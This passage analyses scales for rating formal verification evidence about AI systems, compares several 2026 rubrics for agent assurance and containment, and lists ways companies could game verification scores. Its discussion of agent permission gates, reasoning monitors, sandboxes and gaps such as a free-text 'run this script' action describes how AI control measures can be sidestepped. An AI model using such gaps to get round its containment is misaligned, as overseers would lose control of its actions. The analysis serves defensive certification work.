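The specification scale runs from no specification up to one that would capture everything people want from a system. Hand-written rules for limited properties rank below logic that uses neural networks for hard concepts, but a certifier who needs a compact specification might reasonably prefer the hand-written rules.

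The verifier scale runs from kinds of testing at the lower levels to kinds of mathematical guarantee at the higher ones. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for level 8 or above because they want a guarantee that also covers untested inputs.

The guarantees near the top differ in what happens if the verifier stops early. Suppose the true chance of harm is one in a thousand. A method that is certain to reach the right answer eventually might give an estimate of one in a million after an hour and one in 1,100 after a week. Anyone who stops it after an hour gets false assurance, with no warning that the estimate is far too low. A method that gives sound bounds might give "at most one in 50" after an hour and "at most one in 900" after a week. Both bounds are true, though the earlier one is less useful.

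ARIA's programme accepted levels 7 to 9. It originally sought sound bounds, but later also accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided the method included adversarial training.

### Scoring three mechanisms

These placements are my own, not Dalrymple and colleagues'. I give a position instead of a number where the exact level would not change the comparison.

| Mechanism and property | World model | Specification | Verifier |
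|---|---|---|---|
| A chat model never explains how to make a toxin | 0 | Near the bottom | Below 8 |
| A collision-avoidance network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | 5 | Middle | 8 or above |
| The same network keeps two aircraft apart | 3, if experts audit the equations | Middle | 8 or above only if the proof covers the whole flight |
| A permission gate releases at most three unapproved emails an hour | 5 | Middle | 8 or above |

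Developers train a chat model to refuse by showing it examples and rewarding answers that raters like. The closest thing to a specification is the raters' judgement, which a second network is often trained to imitate. There is no world model, because nobody writes down how an answer would lead to a toxin. The verifier is a set of tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

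The collision-avoidance network appears twice because its score depends on the property being verified. The rule about advice concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so it needs no world model. It scores well on the verifier scale because researchers have proved rules of this kind for every input in a stated range. Verifying that the network keeps aircraft apart requires a world model, which experts could audit to reach level 3, and a proof that follows the network's advice through a whole encounter.

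I put the gate's world model at level 5 because the email limit concerns only what the gate itself releases. But the induction assumes that the clock never runs backwards, so strictly speaking, the proof holds only in worlds where that is true. The specification is a hand-written rule, and the proof covers every sequence of requests the agent could make.

### Problems with the scales

The levels are ordinal. They give an order but not the distance between steps, so adding them makes no sense. Suppose design A has a specification at level 5 and a verifier at level 4, and design B has a specification at level 3 and a verifier at level 7. B has the higher total, 10 to 9. If Dalrymple and colleagues had left out the two verifier levels between 4 and 7, B's verifier would be at level 5 and A would have the higher total, 9 to 8, although neither design had changed.

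A certifier can still rank one design above another if the first scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. This works only when both designs address the same property, and even then many pairs won't be comparable.

Verifier levels are even less useful for comparing evidence about different properties. A company could prove that its chatbot never writes an answer longer than 4,000 tokens, because ordinary code cuts off anything longer. That proof needs no world model and gets a very high verifier level. Another company could pay experts to make 10,000 attempts to get toxin instructions from its chatbot, and report that twelve succeeded. This evidence is far below level 8, but a regulator would learn much more from it about whether the chatbot is dangerous.

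Levels 0 and 5 of the world-model scale are also easy to confuse, because neither has a world model. Level 0 means that the property needs one but nobody has supplied it, and level 5 means that the property doesn't need one. ARIA's thesis notes that a specification about inputs and outputs alone can define robustness to altered inputs but not physical safety of any kind. Level 5 therefore suits login rules and email limits. A developer whose car must not hit anyone can honestly claim level 3 or 4 at best.

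The most serious problem for a standard is that the scales rate the evidence a developer has obtained, not how easily the design lends itself to proof. Before anyone wrote the induction for the email gate, its verifier level was no higher than the chat model's. But a competent engineer could have raised the gate's level in a day or so, and nobody knows how to do the same for the chat model. A standard has to measure this difference if it is to influence companies before they choose a design. ARIA's programme sought a similar property when it set out to turn a frontier model into a neural network "with high verifiability", which a separate proof search would then try to verify.

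A certification body could measure verifiability by giving the same AI prover a fixed budget and the same list of properties for each design, then recording how many it proves. It could also make a small change to each design and record how much work it takes to repair the proofs. Provers are improving quickly, so scores from different years would not be comparable, but the body could still rank designs tested with the same prover. A design might also score badly because the prover was trained on little similar code, so it would be better to use more than one prover.

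### Rubrics published in 2026

*The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on detecting bias in AI systems, says the field has no shared framework for ranking the strength of verification evidence, and offers a first attempt at one. It rates evidence about a system's internal workings from I1 to I4 and evidence about its behaviour in the world from E1 to E5. Formal proof is at I3, below a combined assessment of performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty. The highest level of evidence about behaviour is continuous monitoring in real use.

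The separate external scale is a good idea, because a proof about a network does little to show whether conditions on the road match the developer's assumptions. The internal scale is too coarse for choosing between provable designs. I3 also includes white-box testing and measures of how much of the code the tests ran, so a machine-checked theorem about every input gets the same level as a good set of tests.

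Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, use five levels for agents that work in banks, insurers and hospitals:

| Level | Method | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Simulation | Statistical coverage |
| V2 | Probabilistic model checking of runs up to a fixed length | A bound on the probability of a violation |
| V3 | Run-time monitor | Enforcement while the agent works |
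| V4 | Model checking of runs up to a fixed length | Proof for those runs |
| V5 | Theorem proving | Proof for runs of any length |

The difference between V4 and V5 matters because a proof that covers only runs with three emails can't rule out a gate that releases a fourth. But V3 doesn't belong in this order, because a monitor is a safety mechanism and the other levels are ways of getting evidence about one. A monitor would be V3 whether someone tested it by simulation or proved it correct. Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier levels also have names such as "V7", so "V5" on a certificate could mean the top of this scale or the middle of theirs.

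Tuan and Sanyal also propose a certificate for each agent, but it isn't based on these levels. An agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated scenarios is approved, and one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval. One of their example rules is that a bank's agent must never tell a customer that it has reported them for suspicious activity. An agent that broke this rule in 4 out of 100 scenarios and passed the rest would score 96% and be approved. A pass rate gives every scenario the same weight, so it can't represent a rule that must never be broken.

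Their pilot study also shows how a measure of thoroughness can mislead. They compared four ways of generating test scenarios. Giving a language model a structured description of the industry's rules covered the most regulatory requirements, 48% on average, so a standard that rewarded coverage would have picked that method. But when they ran the scenarios on agents with planted faults, that method caught the smallest share, 40%, while the best caught 57%. There were only 25 faults, so the difference may be chance.

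In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) rate methods by the strongest guarantee each could give. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs someone tested, a distributional one covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every action the AI can take. They rate red-teaming, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and sandboxes as empirical, and training on human feedback as distributional. They rate only their own method as universal, because it proves that the software around an agent obeys a policy whatever action the model chooses. They applied it to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents.

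The rubric rates mechanisms by how strong the evidence could become, which is the right criterion for a design choice, but some of the placements are hard to defend. Training on human feedback is a way of making a model and doesn't produce a bound, so it shouldn't outrank a test. Moon and Varshney rate sandboxes by the products people usually run, which nobody has formally verified. But the seL4 kernel keeps programs apart and comes with a proof, so by their definition a sandbox can reach the universal level.

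### Other measures

Engineers already use several numbers that a standard could adopt more easily than a new scale.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level, such as EAL6 | The kind of evidence evaluators examined | Whether the proved property matters to the buyer |
| Share of code proved | How much of a program has checked proofs | Which property each proof covers, and what the remaining code does |
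| Certified accuracy | The share of test inputs that a network gets right, with a proof that small changes won't alter the answer | Inputs unlike the test set, and larger changes |
| Proof effort per line of code | How hard the proof was | The difficulty of the property and the quality of the tools |
| Size of the trusted base | How much people must trust without proof | How likely the trusted parts are to be wrong |

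Proof effort is the only one of these measures that comes close to showing how easy a design is to verify. The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for each line of code, and the proofs for SymCrypt have about seven and a half. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different proof languages and proved different things. A developer can also lower the ratio by padding the code. Spreading the same program over twice as many lines cuts the ratio by almost half if the proof hardly changes.

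The trusted base is the most useful measure for finding where a system might fail, since most of the bugs found in verified systems were outside the proofs. But counting only lines of code misses much of the trusted base. Moon and Varshney say their guarantee depends on, among other things, the policy itself and the assumption that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified software. A line count would include neither, but the guarantee fails if either is wrong.

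### How to game a score

A company can raise its score without making its product safer by narrowing the specification. Suppose a collision-avoidance rule should hold for aircraft up to 60,000 feet away, and the verifier finds a counterexample at 3,000 feet. The company could restate the rule for distances between 5,000 and 60,000 feet and get a proof. The new rule would exclude only the closest 8% of the range, but that is where collisions happen, and the verifier level would be as high as if the proof covered the full range.

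A specification can also be vacuous, meaning it holds only because its condition never arises. "If the approval service reports an emergency, the gate sends nothing" is easy to prove for a gate whose approval service has no way to report an emergency. Two disclosures would expose this: an example run in which the condition is true, and a deliberately broken version of the gate on which the proof fails. The second matters because a specification that also accepts broken gates is worthless. Moon and Varshney's pipeline, in which language models write the specifications, includes automatic checks for both faults.

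A company can also raise its score by moving risk outside the verification boundary. Suppose a product has 1,000 lines with proofs and 1,000 without, so its share of proved code is 50%. If the company moves 800 of the unproved lines into a separate library and stops counting them, the share rises to 83%, although the customer still runs the same code.

With an agent, the boundary can move in a less obvious way, because even a proof that covers every action the agent can take depends on what counts as one action. If the list includes "run this script", the gate may check that the agent is allowed to run scripts without checking what the script does. A certifier should ask for the full list of actions and look for any that accept free text or code.

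The world-model scale gives developers an incentive to choose specifications that need no world model. A carmaker whose specification says that the car never hits anyone needs a model of the street, and would find even level 3 hard to reach. If it changes the specification to "the car brakes whenever the sensors report an obstacle", it needs no such model and can claim level 5. The new rule may be worth proving, but the proof no longer covers the risk that the sensors miss someone.

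*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what to check when a developer offers formal verification as evidence. The proofs must be sound, the tools must be qualified for the job, and the verified model must correspond to the deployed system. Reviewers must also be able to trace the assumptions and see whether the proofs cover the critical properties. This last check works only if someone other than the developer decides which properties are critical, since the developer could leave out any it failed to prove.

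| Way of gaming the score | Disclosure that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Dropping inputs on which the proof fails | Every property the company tried to prove, with counterexamples and time-outs |
| Using a condition that never arises | A run that meets the condition, and a broken design that fails the proof |
| Moving code out of the count | All the code in the product, including libraries, with the change since the last release |
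| Allowing an action that can do anything | The full list of actions and what each one accepts |
| Replacing a rule about the world with one about inputs | The hazard the rule is meant to prevent, and the evidence for each step between them |

The certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose would help to enforce such disclosures, despite its weak verdict. It states the agent's permissions and rules and includes the test results, and its digital signature ties it to one version of the code, the model and the description of the industry's rules. The certificate becomes invalid if any of these changes, and it expires after a set time. A company therefore couldn't verify a simple version of its gate and then sell a more complicated one under the same certificate.

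A company can still hide its failed attempts, because a certifier sees only the runs the company chooses to report. For a collision-avoidance network, the certifier can remedy this simply by taking the network file, extending the range of distances back to zero, and running the verifier itself.
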